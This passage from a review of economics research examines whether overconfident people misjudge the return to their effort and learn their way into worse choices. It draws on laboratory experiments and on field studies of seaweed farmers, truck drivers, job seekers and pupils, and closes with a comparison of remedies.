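Özyılmaz tested whether acting on the misjudgement made it worse by showing one group the results of their own investments and another group the results of a fixed investment of 100. Suppose a participant's ability is 40 but they are certain it is 80, and the quality of the project is 50. If they see the results of the fixed investment, they estimate the quality at (40 + 100)/(80 + 100) × 50, or about 39. If they see the results of their own investments, their estimate and investment fall together until both settle at about 32. The theory therefore predicts that seeing the results of their own investments adds about seven points to this person's error.

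The overconfident participants showed no clear difference of this kind:

| Period | Shortfall with results from a fixed investment | Shortfall with results from own investments |
|---|---|---|
| 501 | 6.4 | 14.1 |
| 701 | 8.6 | 13.7 |
| 901 | 11.6 | 10.0 |

In the first two rows, people who saw the results of their own choices were further from the best investment, as the theory predicts. In the last row, they were slightly closer. But each group had only about 20 overconfident members, so any of these differences could be due to chance. The margin of error in the last row is about plus or minus nine points. The experiment therefore doesn't support self-defeating learning, but it also doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one in the example.

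Özyılmaz suggests that people learned more about themselves from their own choices, which offset the harm. The overconfident participants lowered their average estimate of their ability, although someone using Bayes' rule would have learned almost nothing about that ability from these results. The estimate appeared to fall further among those who saw the results of their own choices, but this difference was not clear either.

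By the end, 22% of the overconfident participants (about nine people) gave their true ability some chance, while 13% of the other participants (about eleven people) had come to rule out a true ability they had earlier thought possible. Neither change could happen under Bayes' rule. Some people may simply have answered the same question differently the second time. Those classified as overconfident because of one extreme answer will tend to give a less extreme answer later, even if they have learned nothing. This could account for part of the apparent progress in self-knowledge, and the same caution applies to the before-and-after comparison in Bonn.

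### An unreliable marker

Marray, Krishna and Tang (2020), in *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?*, also found a misjudgement but no sign that it grew. Their 189 participants, recruited online, took five short verbal reasoning tests. A computer credited only half of the correct answers. Participants knew that it missed a fixed share but not how large the share was. They received 5 cents for each credited answer.

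After each test, participants could bid to take another that would be marked accurately and pay 20 cents per correct answer. Their bids showed how many questions they thought they could get right. Someone who received two marks and bid 80 cents expected to get four answers right, and so presumably believed that the computer accepted half of their correct answers. With the same two marks, a bid of $1.20 meant that they expected six and believed it accepted only a third.

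Participants guessed their score on the first test; 149 overestimated it and 40 did not. After that test, the overconfident group thought on average that the computer accepted 31% of correct answers, while the others thought it accepted 76%. After the fifth test, the figures were 31% and 72%. Marray and colleagues conclude that overconfident people underestimate the share of correct answers the computer accepts, but find no evidence that this comes from the way those people learn.

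Measurement may have started too late to detect much learning. Participants made their first bid after seeing their first marks, and in Bonn most of the error had already appeared by then. If the error had then grown in the same proportion as in Bonn, belief in the marker would have fallen by about one percentage point per test. Marray and colleagues estimate a fall of 0.3 points, with a margin of error just wide enough to include one point.

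Part of the gap between the two groups also comes from how it is measured. A participant who happens to do badly on the first test is more likely to count as overconfident. The same bad score lowers the number of marks, which lowers the belief that Marray and colleagues calculate from them. Bids can mislead too, because a person who is tired of tests will bid less and so appear to trust the marker more. The error can reinforce itself only if people who distrust the marker try less hard and so get lower marks. With eight fairly easy questions at 5 cents each, slightly less effort may have made little difference to marks.

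### From a wrong belief to less work

Participants in Bonn and Santa Barbara chose a number on a screen, and choosing a high number took no more effort than choosing a low one. Drobner and Orhun's *Misguided Effort* (2025) examines whether misjudging the return to effort changes how much work people do. 2,011 people in the United States took part in that study online, according to Drobner's doctoral dissertation, *The Evolution and Economic Consequences of Overconfidence* (2025).

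The preregistered plan for *The Dark Side of Overconfidence* (Drobner and Orhun, 2023) describes an artificial labour market with two employers, called evaluators. Participants first do a quiz with 12 logic puzzles and estimate their chance of being in the top half of a group of four. One evaluator then pays $2 to those in the top half and nothing to the rest. The other tosses a coin and pays $2 for heads. Participants see what each evaluator paid them but don't know which one rewards performance.

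Only people who received $2 from one evaluator and nothing from the other continue. They then decode numbers into text up to 25 times and can stop whenever they like. The evaluator who gave them the $2 also determines their pay for this work, which is 10 cents per correct answer if that evaluator rewards performance and nothing if that evaluator tosses coins.

Suppose a person thinks they have an 80% chance of being in the top half, when the true chance is 50%. If the first evaluator paid them $2, they will think there is an 80% chance that this evaluator rewards good performance, and expect 8 cents for each correct answer. If the first evaluator paid nothing, they will put that chance at 20% and expect 2 cents. Someone with an accurate view of their ability would expect 5 cents in both cases. Overconfidence therefore makes people too optimistic about the return to effort after a good result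 and too pessimistic after a bad one.

Participants in this design cannot learn about their ability from the payments, so they cannot correct themselves as participants in the other experiments could. Whether or not someone is in the top half, the coin's result will differ from the performance evaluator's half of the time. A rational person who receives one payment of $2 and one of nothing should therefore keep the same opinion of their quiz performance.

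Drobner and Orhun also changed people's confidence directly, by giving some an easier version of the last five puzzles. In a trial run, people with the easy version put their chance of reaching the top half at 65% on average, and those with the hard version put it at 53%. The first group overestimated their chances by 9 percentage points, and the second underestimated theirs by 2.

The results were in the predicted direction. Overconfident people who had a poor first result blamed it on a low return to effort and then did less work on the decoding task. Underconfident people overestimated the return and did more. *Misguided Effort* presents this as the first causal evidence that a wrong belief about ability changes people's behavior by distorting their beliefs about their circumstances.

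This result bears on the conflict between theories of confidence described earlier. Confidence made people work harder in experiments that left only ability uncertain. Here, it made people work less if they had a bad result to explain and did not know the return to effort. But the experiment cannot show whether the misjudgement would have grown, because it ended after one change of effort, before participants could see the results of working less and revise their beliefs again.

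Disappointment can also reduce effort without changing people's beliefs about the return. Götte and Kozakiewicz mention related research by Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, in which people mistake disappointment for dislike of a task. They then work less because effort seems more unpleasant, even if they know exactly what it brings. Two features of the labour market experiment help to separate this explanation from a change in beliefs. Before the decoding starts, Drobner and Orhun ask people whether they think effort will pay, and everyone who reaches the decoding has received the same total payment from the two evaluators.

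### Few people in the traps

A wrong belief about ability can mislead people in another way. In *Learning with Misspecified Models* (Galindo 2023), 86 students at New York University took quizzes on six subjects. For each subject, they then chose 11 times among three gambles and saw ten results after every choice. The gambles' chances of success depended on the student's quiz score and on an unknown state that could be low, medium or high.

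Galindo set the chances of success so that some wrong beliefs would lead to results that seemed to confirm them. Suppose a student has a medium score but is certain it is high, and the state is medium. The best gamble would succeed 65% of the time, but if the student believes the state is low, they will choose a different gamble that succeeds 45% of the time. That gamble would also succeed 45% of the time for a student with a high score in a low state. The results therefore match what the student expects, and a student who never doubts their score will stay with the worse gamble.

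Galindo classes 17% of the students as caught in such a trap and 38% as having learned the state. More than half of the remaining 45% had faced a possible trap and avoided it, but failed to find the best gamble.

How students responded to news explains more of the mistakes. After a worse batch of results than usual, they tended to choose as if the state were lower, but after a better batch they did not choose as if it were higher, and if anything moved slightly the other way. Someone with a fixed view of their ability would have adjusted in both directions. The students appeared to credit their ability for successes and blame the state for failures. Some who had judged their score correctly at the start came to overrate it, which cannot happen in the 2018 model.

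Galindo also had some students learn about the score of another person, knowing only that person's gender and whether they were American. Students responded to good and bad news about the other person much as they did to news about themselves. In Bonn, by contrast, people who started with beliefs that were too high learned more accurately about someone else than about themselves. Galindo suggests that the reasons for the similar responses may differ, and that students who discovered they had underrated another person then overcompensated. The evidence on beliefs about ability is indirect, because Galindo did not ask for them during the task but inferred them from which of three tables of chances a student chose to look at.

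### Why the results on self-defeating learning differ

The experiments mostly agree that a wrong view of ability leads people to misjudge the other unknown, but not on whether acting on the misjudgement makes it worse:

| Experiment | Did people with a wrong view of ability misjudge the other unknown? | Did acting on the misjudgement make it worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Götte and Kozakiewicz | Yes, overconfident men guessed about 4.5 too low on a scale from −10 to 10 | Yes, by about 1.8 |
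| Özyılmaz | Yes, overconfident people invested about 10 points too little on a scale from 0 to 100 | No clear difference by the end |
| Marray and colleagues | Yes, though the measure may exaggerate the gap | No sign of it after the first test |
| Galindo | Some did, but biased responses to news explain more of the errors | No direct comparison |
| *Misguided Effort* | Yes, and it changed their effort | No later feedback to test it |

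Only the Bonn and Santa Barbara experiments compared feedback on people's own choices with feedback on a fixed choice, and the Bonn comparison was much more precise. The same 79 overconfident men took part in both conditions, with three numbers each, and random variation barely affected their payoffs. In Santa Barbara, each person had one project and one type of feedback, so the experiment compared two small, separate groups. A moderate effect could easily show up in the Bonn experiment but not in the Santa Barbara one.

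The experiments also gave participants different kinds of help. A man in Bonn could look up his latest payoff and forget the earlier ones, so he could miss that his tables gave a different answer after every guess. The Statistician's Report combined all results from the beginning. For people who saw the results of their own investments, it still included results from before they had reduced the amount they invested, which slowed the fall in their estimates. It also gave good and bad news equal weight, whereas the students in Galindo's experiment could weigh news as they liked. An experiment that helps people with their calculations prevents mistakes they would make by themselves, so it may miss part of how the error arises in practice.

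The length of the experiment may matter as well. In Bonn, the comparison covered only four guesses, too few for most people to rethink their rank before the error had grown. Özyılmaz's participants had hundreds of periods to rethink their ability. If feedback on one's own choices first deepens the error and later exposes its cause, the gap should open early and then close. The Santa Barbara figures fit this pattern but are too uncertain to establish it. A larger experiment of the same length could test this explanation by asking people about their ability at regular intervals, as long as the questions did not make them think harder about it.

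Telling people how a problem works may make them slower to learn from its results. *Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024) reports an experiment on base-rate neglect, the tendency to judge a piece of evidence without considering how common the thing it points to is. For example, someone may treat a positive result from a fairly accurate medical test as near proof of a disease, even if the disease is very rare. Participants who were told more about the problem at the start learned less from feedback. A likely reason is that the extra information let them work out an answer they trusted, so they paid less attention to results that contradicted it.

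Participants in Bonn and Santa Barbara knew the exact formula by which their ability and choices determined their payoffs. This allowed them to draw precise conclusions from a wrong belief about their ability, and may have discouraged them from questioning that belief. People without such a formula would probably make cruder inferences about the return to their effort, but they might also notice more easily that trying harder had worked better than they expected.

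## Where does the error occur in working life, and what has corrected it?

People at work rarely have a formula like the ones in the laboratory, but many have years of practice, and field studies can show how much they learn from it. These studies are less useful for explaining why people sometimes learn so little, because most compare what people believe with what then happens, so the reason a wrong belief survives has to be inferred. Several also measure beliefs about the level of output, not about the return to effort.

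### Seaweed farmers and pod size

In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) studied farmers in Nusa Penida, an Indonesian district where people have grown seaweed since the early 1980s. A farmer cuts seaweed from the last harvest into pieces called pods, ties them to lines between stakes in shallow water, and harvests them 35 to 40 days later. The average farmer had done this for 18 years, long enough for well over a hundred harvests.

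Nearly all of the 489 farmers in the survey could state the distance between their lines and what they thought the best distance was. But 86% could not say how big their pods were, and 87% would not guess the best size. Among farmers whose pods the researchers weighed, a farmer's pods typically spanned a range of 39 grams, about a third of the average weight.

The researchers ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers to find out whether pod size mattered. Sixty-five farmers cut pods in their usual way, and the team sorted these into small, medium and large before planting them on separate lines. For the other 52, the team planted pods of set weights, covering a wider range of sizes, and also compared spacings of 15 and 20 centimetres.

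A typical farmer would have earned an estimated 7% more by moving from their average size to the best of the three size groups, and 23% more by moving from the worst group to the best. In the trials with set weights, the estimated gain over the farmer's average size was 38%. The farmers had done much better with distance, which they kept track of. Most already used about 15 centimetres, and this was the better distance for 80% of them.

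Hanna and colleagues predicted these gains from past prices, assuming that farmers would change nothing else, and did not measure incomes afterwards. Each trial covered only one harvest on one plot. But it included about 300 pods per farmer, and for most farmers the differences between sizes were too large to put down to chance.

The farmers saw the results as they came in, and many helped with the planting and weighing. When the team returned a few months later, before giving anyone a summary, pod sizes had not clearly changed relative to a control group. The team then gave each farmer a simple table of yields by pod size on their own plot and discussed it with them. About two months later, the share of farmers who said they had changed a technique had risen by 16 percentage points relative to the control group, and their pods were about 7 grams heavier than the control group's trend would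 predict. The 7-gram difference alone could be due to chance, but the change between the two visits is clearer.

Farmers responded less where the estimated gains were larger. After the summary, those who had tested their own sizes increased their average pod size by about 11 grams relative to the control group. Those who had tested set weights increased it by only 2 grams, which is no clear change. However, average size is a crude measure of the response, because the team advised some farmers to plant bigger pods and others to plant smaller ones.

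This study comes closer than most to identifying a mechanism. The farmers had plenty of experience and variation in pod size to learn from, yet they got pod size wrong, and it was the one input they could not describe. More raw data had little effect and a summary had more, as the theory of selective attention implies. The farmers could probably feel the differences in size, since laboratory studies show that people can detect a 2% difference in weight. Poor arithmetic is also an unlikely explanation, because they had found a good distance between pods.

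But the summary came with a visit, an explanation and a recommended size, so some farmers may simply have followed advice. At the start, though, only about 10% said they would change their methods on the recommendation of a friend, the government or a non-governmental organisation, while about 40% said they would do so because of results from other plots. The farmers also knew a summary was coming, so they had less reason to study the raw results themselves.

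### Which inputs people overlook

When farmers see each line's yield at harvest, they can still see the distance between pods, but they would have to remember the pods' original size from five weeks earlier. Hanna and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to notice an input that leaves a record. Similarly, a student may know how many hours they studied for an exam but not how they split those hours between rereading notes and testing themselves.

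Experience with something similar can teach people to pay attention to the wrong things. With other crops, the distance between seeds may matter much more than their size. Hanna and colleagues also retell the story of farmers in northern India who replaced their bullocks with tractors. The farmers did not clean the air filters or change the oil filters, which bullocks do not have. In cold weather they put blankets over the hoods to keep the tractors warm, which could make the engines overheat. They carried on despite advice from a foreign consultant.

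The more inputs a job has, the more likely people are to overlook something important. Let N be the number of inputs, p the chance that any one of them matters, and q the chance that the person expects it to matter. The chance of dismissing at least one important input at the start is

1 − [pq + (1 − p)]ᴺ.

If p = 0.2 and q = 0.8, this is 18% for a job with five inputs and 56% for a job with twenty.

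Experienced people in other occupations also seem to overlook things. Hanna and colleagues describe a study of Indian textile plants by Bloom and others, in which free consulting raised productivity by 17% without new machinery. The advice included recording defects and clearing rubbish from the factory floor. Since the floor's cleanliness varied, managers could have learned from their own records that it mattered. In a study by Allen and others, teachers watched recordings of their own lessons with an expert who pointed out details. The effect on their pupils' test scores the following year was equivalent to moving a pupil from the 50th to the 59th percentile.

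These two studies are weaker evidence about attention than the seaweed trials. To show that managers had overlooked the state of the floor, for example, researchers would have had to ask them beforehand how often anyone cleaned it. The experts may also have taught managers and teachers things they could not have learned from their own experience.

### Truck drivers and their weekly miles

Long-distance truck drivers get feedback that is hard to overlook. Firms usually pay them by the mile, so every week they learn how far they drove and what they earned. Hoffman and Burks (2020), in *Worker overconfidence*, followed 895 new drivers at a large American firm for up to two years. Each week, drivers were asked on the truck's computer how many paid miles they expected to drive in the next pay week.

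At first, drivers overestimated how far they would drive each week by about 500 miles, or about 25% of the distance they actually drove. After 100 weeks, they still overestimated by 150 to 200 miles. Many drivers quit during this time, but the pattern was similar among those who stayed for at least 75 weeks. On average, drivers answered 28% of the messages, but adjusting for this made little difference to the main estimates.

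The drivers took their results into account. Those who had driven further in the past expected to drive further in future, and they gave their own record more weight as it grew longer. Individual drivers underestimated how far they would drive in 35% of weeks. Their main problem seems to have been that they learned slowly.

Hoffman and Burks estimate how slowly with a model in which drivers start with too high an opinion of their mileage and gradually replace it with the average of their results. A driver's mileage varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 708 miles. Drivers revised their expectations as if it were 1,673 miles, so they treated each week's result as much less informative than it was. Their initial overestimate in this model is 674 miles, and it shrinks as follows:

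| Weeks of results | Weight on own record under Bayes' rule | Weight drivers gave it | Overestimate left under Bayes' rule | Overestimate drivers still had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77% | 38% | 153 miles | 419 miles |
| 50 | 89% | 60% | 71 miles | 267 miles |
| 100 | 94% | 75% | 37 miles | 167 miles |

Unlike a stable belief, an error of this kind eventually disappears, but many drivers leave the job long before then.

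The model describes how fast drivers learn but doesn't explain why they learn at that speed. Drivers would also appear to learn slowly if they forgot some of their bad weeks, as the store managers in the earlier study forgot their bad rankings. Hoffman and Burks leave open whether drivers overrated their own skill or were too optimistic about traffic and other conditions.

Drivers may simply have reported what they hoped for, or what they would achieve if nothing went wrong. To test this, the researchers offered randomly chosen drivers at a second firm up to $10 a week for accurate predictions, and later offered some of them up to $50. Neither sum had a clear effect. Drivers in this group overestimated by about 250 miles on average, and the results rule out either payment eliminating that error, but not reducing it by 100 miles.

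None of this shows that drivers misjudged the return to effort. Nobody asked them how many miles they would add by working another hour or planning their routes better. Managers said that drivers often worked up to the legal limit of about 60 hours a week, which left little room to add hours. The drivers overestimated their level of output, but in the estimated model they blamed bad luck for their disappointing weeks, so the downward spiral in the 2018 model need not begin.

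### Job seekers who stay hopeful

Job seekers get much less feedback than drivers. A search usually ends with its first success, so until then they learn mainly from rejections and silence. In a survey in Michigan and Maryland between 1996 and 1998, 1,487 job seekers expected to need another 6.8 weeks on average to find work. Spinnewijn calculates that they needed more than 23 weeks. Over 80% of them underestimated how long it would take.

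The survey also contains a hint that job seekers both overrate their chances and underrate what searching harder would add, a combination that the first section showed to be possible. Among people with similar observable characteristics, those who searched twice as often found work 3.4 weeks sooner but expected to find it only 2.0 weeks sooner.

Spinnewijn treats this result with caution. People who search often may have better prospects for other reasons, or may search more because they have noticed good opportunities. The comparison is also between different people. It shows that frequent searchers underestimated their advantage over other job seekers, but only a question like the one in the New Jersey survey would show what any of them believed about the return to their own effort.

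False optimism may also make some incentives ineffective. Governments sometimes cut benefits after a fixed period to encourage people to search harder from the start. Someone who expects to find work within seven weeks has little reason to worry about a cut after six months. Spinnewijn therefore argues that the threat of a distant cut does little to motivate optimistic job seekers, and that in some cases benefits should rise during a spell of unemployment.

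Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa (2021), in *Job Seekers' Perceptions and Employment Prospects*, found that a long search does not correct the optimism. They used the New Jersey survey and a national survey that questioned 948 unemployed Americans, some repeatedly, between 2012 and 2019. The answers did help predict who would find work. In the national survey, people who put their chance of finding work within three months 10 percentage points higher were about 6 points more likely to find it.

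Newly unemployed people in the national survey were right on average about their chances of finding work, but the long-term unemployed were much too optimistic. As time out of work increased, the share of people who found work fell about twice as fast as their estimates did. Even this fall in estimates came from the more hopeful people finding work and leaving the sample. When Mueller and colleagues followed the same people over time, estimates did not clearly change in the national survey and rose by about 2 percentage points a month in New Jersey.

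Failure should lower a person's estimate of their chances, even if their true chances never change. Suppose half of all job seekers have a 60% chance of finding work in any three months and the other half have a 20% chance. Nobody knows which group they belong to, so everybody starts by estimating 40%, which is right on average. After three months, two thirds of those still searching belong to the group with poor chances, and the average chance is 33%. After nine months it is 24%, so someone who still estimates 40% has become too optimistic.

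Mueller and colleagues attribute about 85% of the fall in job-finding rates to this kind of sorting, although the margin of error is wide. Using a model of job search, they also estimate that correcting the wrong beliefs would lower the share of workers who are unemployed for more than six months by 2 to 3 percentage points. In such a model, people who do not know that they will get few offers are too choosy about which ones they accept, so they search for longer.

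In the model, people therefore lose out by choosing badly between offers, and a wrong belief about the return to effort might add to that loss. The surveys do not show why people stay hopeful after months of failure. They may forget rejections, try to keep their spirits up, or misjudge how much a rejection reveals. Mueller and colleagues mention two experiments in which information helped. In one, tailored information changed the range of jobs people considered, and in the other, information improved people's chances of finding work again.

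### Pupils and the gain from staying at school

Pupils who are about to leave school cannot learn the return to more schooling from their own experience. Nobody can both leave after eighth grade and finish secondary school, and the difference in earnings appears only years later. In *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling*, Jensen found that eighth-grade boys in the Dominican Republic thought secondary school would add very little to their earnings, although the measured gain was high.

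*Impact of Information on the Returns to Education*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials of anti-poverty policies, describes how the researchers measured actual and perceived earnings. They surveyed 20 households in each of 150 areas and asked the men about their education and earnings. They then asked 15 boys at the school serving each area to estimate average earnings.

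Jensen told boys at randomly chosen schools the measured returns to schooling. Over the next four years, they completed on average 0.20 to 0.35 more years of school than boys at the other schools. Because the schools were chosen at random, we can attribute the extra schooling to the information.

J-PAL reports that boys from the poorest households changed their beliefs about as much as the others after receiving the information, but their schooling did not rise significantly. The likely obstacle was the cost of school or the need to earn money. Their situation resembles the first section's example of a person who judges the return correctly but finds the effort hard to make.

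The measured return is also an imperfect standard for judging whether a belief is correct. It comes from comparing men who had more schooling with men who had less, and these men may also have differed in ability or family background, so a particular boy might gain less from another year than the comparison suggests. The experiment shows that he would respond to the figure, but not whether the figure is right for him.

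### What each remedy can repair

The remedies in these studies and in the theory help in four ways. Which one works depends on why the person's belief has stayed wrong.

| What the remedy supplies | What it can repair | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Results at other effort levels | Giving up after early bad luck, or never having tried | A fixed wrong belief about ability or about how effort pays |
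| Attention to a neglected variable | Missing a pattern in one's own results | A lack of variation in those results |
| Other people's results | Ignorance about choices that a person makes only once, or whose results are very noisy | Returns that differ between people, or costs that prevent a person from acting |
| A truer view of one's ability | Blaming a low return for results that fall short because of overconfidence | A lack of results from higher effort, or a misunderstanding of how pay depends on effort |

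People who have given up too early may need a push to try again and see the results they missed. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2017) studied a similar push, although it affected people's choice of route and not their level of effort. It found that a strike on the London Underground made many commuters try new routes, and that some kept using them after normal service returned. These commuters had apparently been taking a worse route because they had never tried the better one.

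A commuter can easily tell how long a new route takes, but farmers can find it harder to learn from trying something new. The seaweed trials with set weights gave farmers results for weights they did not normally use, yet these results had no clear effect until the team summarised them. In a study by Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, farmers who had watched a fertiliser trial on their own plot or a neighbour's used slightly more fertiliser, but only temporarily. Hanna and colleagues suggest that such farmers may see that fertiliser works without noticing the details of how to use it, then get poor results on their own and give up.

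Noise can also make a trial too long to be practical. Suppose a truck driver wants to know whether planning routes more carefully adds 200 miles a week, about a tenth of the usual total. Weekly mileage varies so much that the driver would need about 100 weeks with careful planning and 100 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors. A person whose model rules out the truth cannot learn it even from a long trial.

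Drawing attention to a neglected variable is easier, because it can use results people already have, but those results must vary enough. Sorting the farmers' own pods pointed to a gain of 7%, while testing a wider range of sizes pointed to 38%. Different farmers took part in the two kinds of trial, but the gap suggests that a summary of their past harvests would have missed much of the possible gain. Similarly, a table of output by pace could show an overconfident person their error if their effort has varied, but an employee who has worked at the same pace for years would learn nothing from it.

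People can use other people's results when they cannot collect enough of their own. If 50 drivers each tried careful planning for two weeks and their usual habits for another two, they would produce as many results as one driver could in almost four years. This helps only if the return is similar for everyone. Among the farmers who tested their own pods, about half got the best yield from the largest pods and about 30% from the smallest, so copying a neighbour's best size would often have been a mistake.

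People must also be able to see what others put in. Researchers in the Dominican Republic could ask men how long they had been at school and compare their earnings, but effort is harder to observe, so families in Piketty's model learn little from one another's incomes. Trust also matters. In the Indian textile plants, recommendations worked better when the consultants also helped managers carry them out.

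Even reliable figures on other people's returns may not correct the overconfident person in the effort model. If they hear that others get a return of 1, they may believe that their own circumstances are worse, and their results will seem to confirm this. If they instead accept that their return is also 1, they have to explain why they produce less than their supposed ability implies, and they may begin to doubt that ability.

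Telling this person their true ability would be more direct. They have settled on an effort of 0.618, which produces 1.618. Once they knew their ability was 1, they could work out that the return is exactly 1, and they would raise their effort to the best level without a new trial. The same information would not help a farmer who overlooks pod size or someone who judged their ability accurately but gave up after one failure. It can also reduce effort, as it did in the slider experiment, if overconfidence was keeping the person working.

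There is little field evidence on this last remedy. At the second trucking firm, the researchers told some drivers that truckers tend to be overconfident. Those drivers' predictions fell somewhat, but the effect seemed to fade with time. A driver can accept a fact about truckers in general and still believe that they are an exception. No one pointed out to the drivers at the first firm their own past errors, and Hoffman and Burks think that such feedback might have corrected their beliefs sooner.

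Employers hold the records needed for such feedback, but they may not want to give it. Drivers who expected to drive 100 miles more per week were about 6% less likely to quit, even after controlling for their past mileage. In a simulation by Hoffman and Burks, removing overconfidence raised drivers' welfare by about 5%. But it also lowered the share still with the firm after 60 weeks from 41% to 24%, and cut the firm's profit per driver from about $4,100 to $1,100. These figures assume that drivers do not also overrate their prospects in other jobs. The firm also paid for the drivers' training. Training is less worthwhile for a firm if drivers leave sooner, so firms might offer less of it to drivers who knew how far they would really drive.
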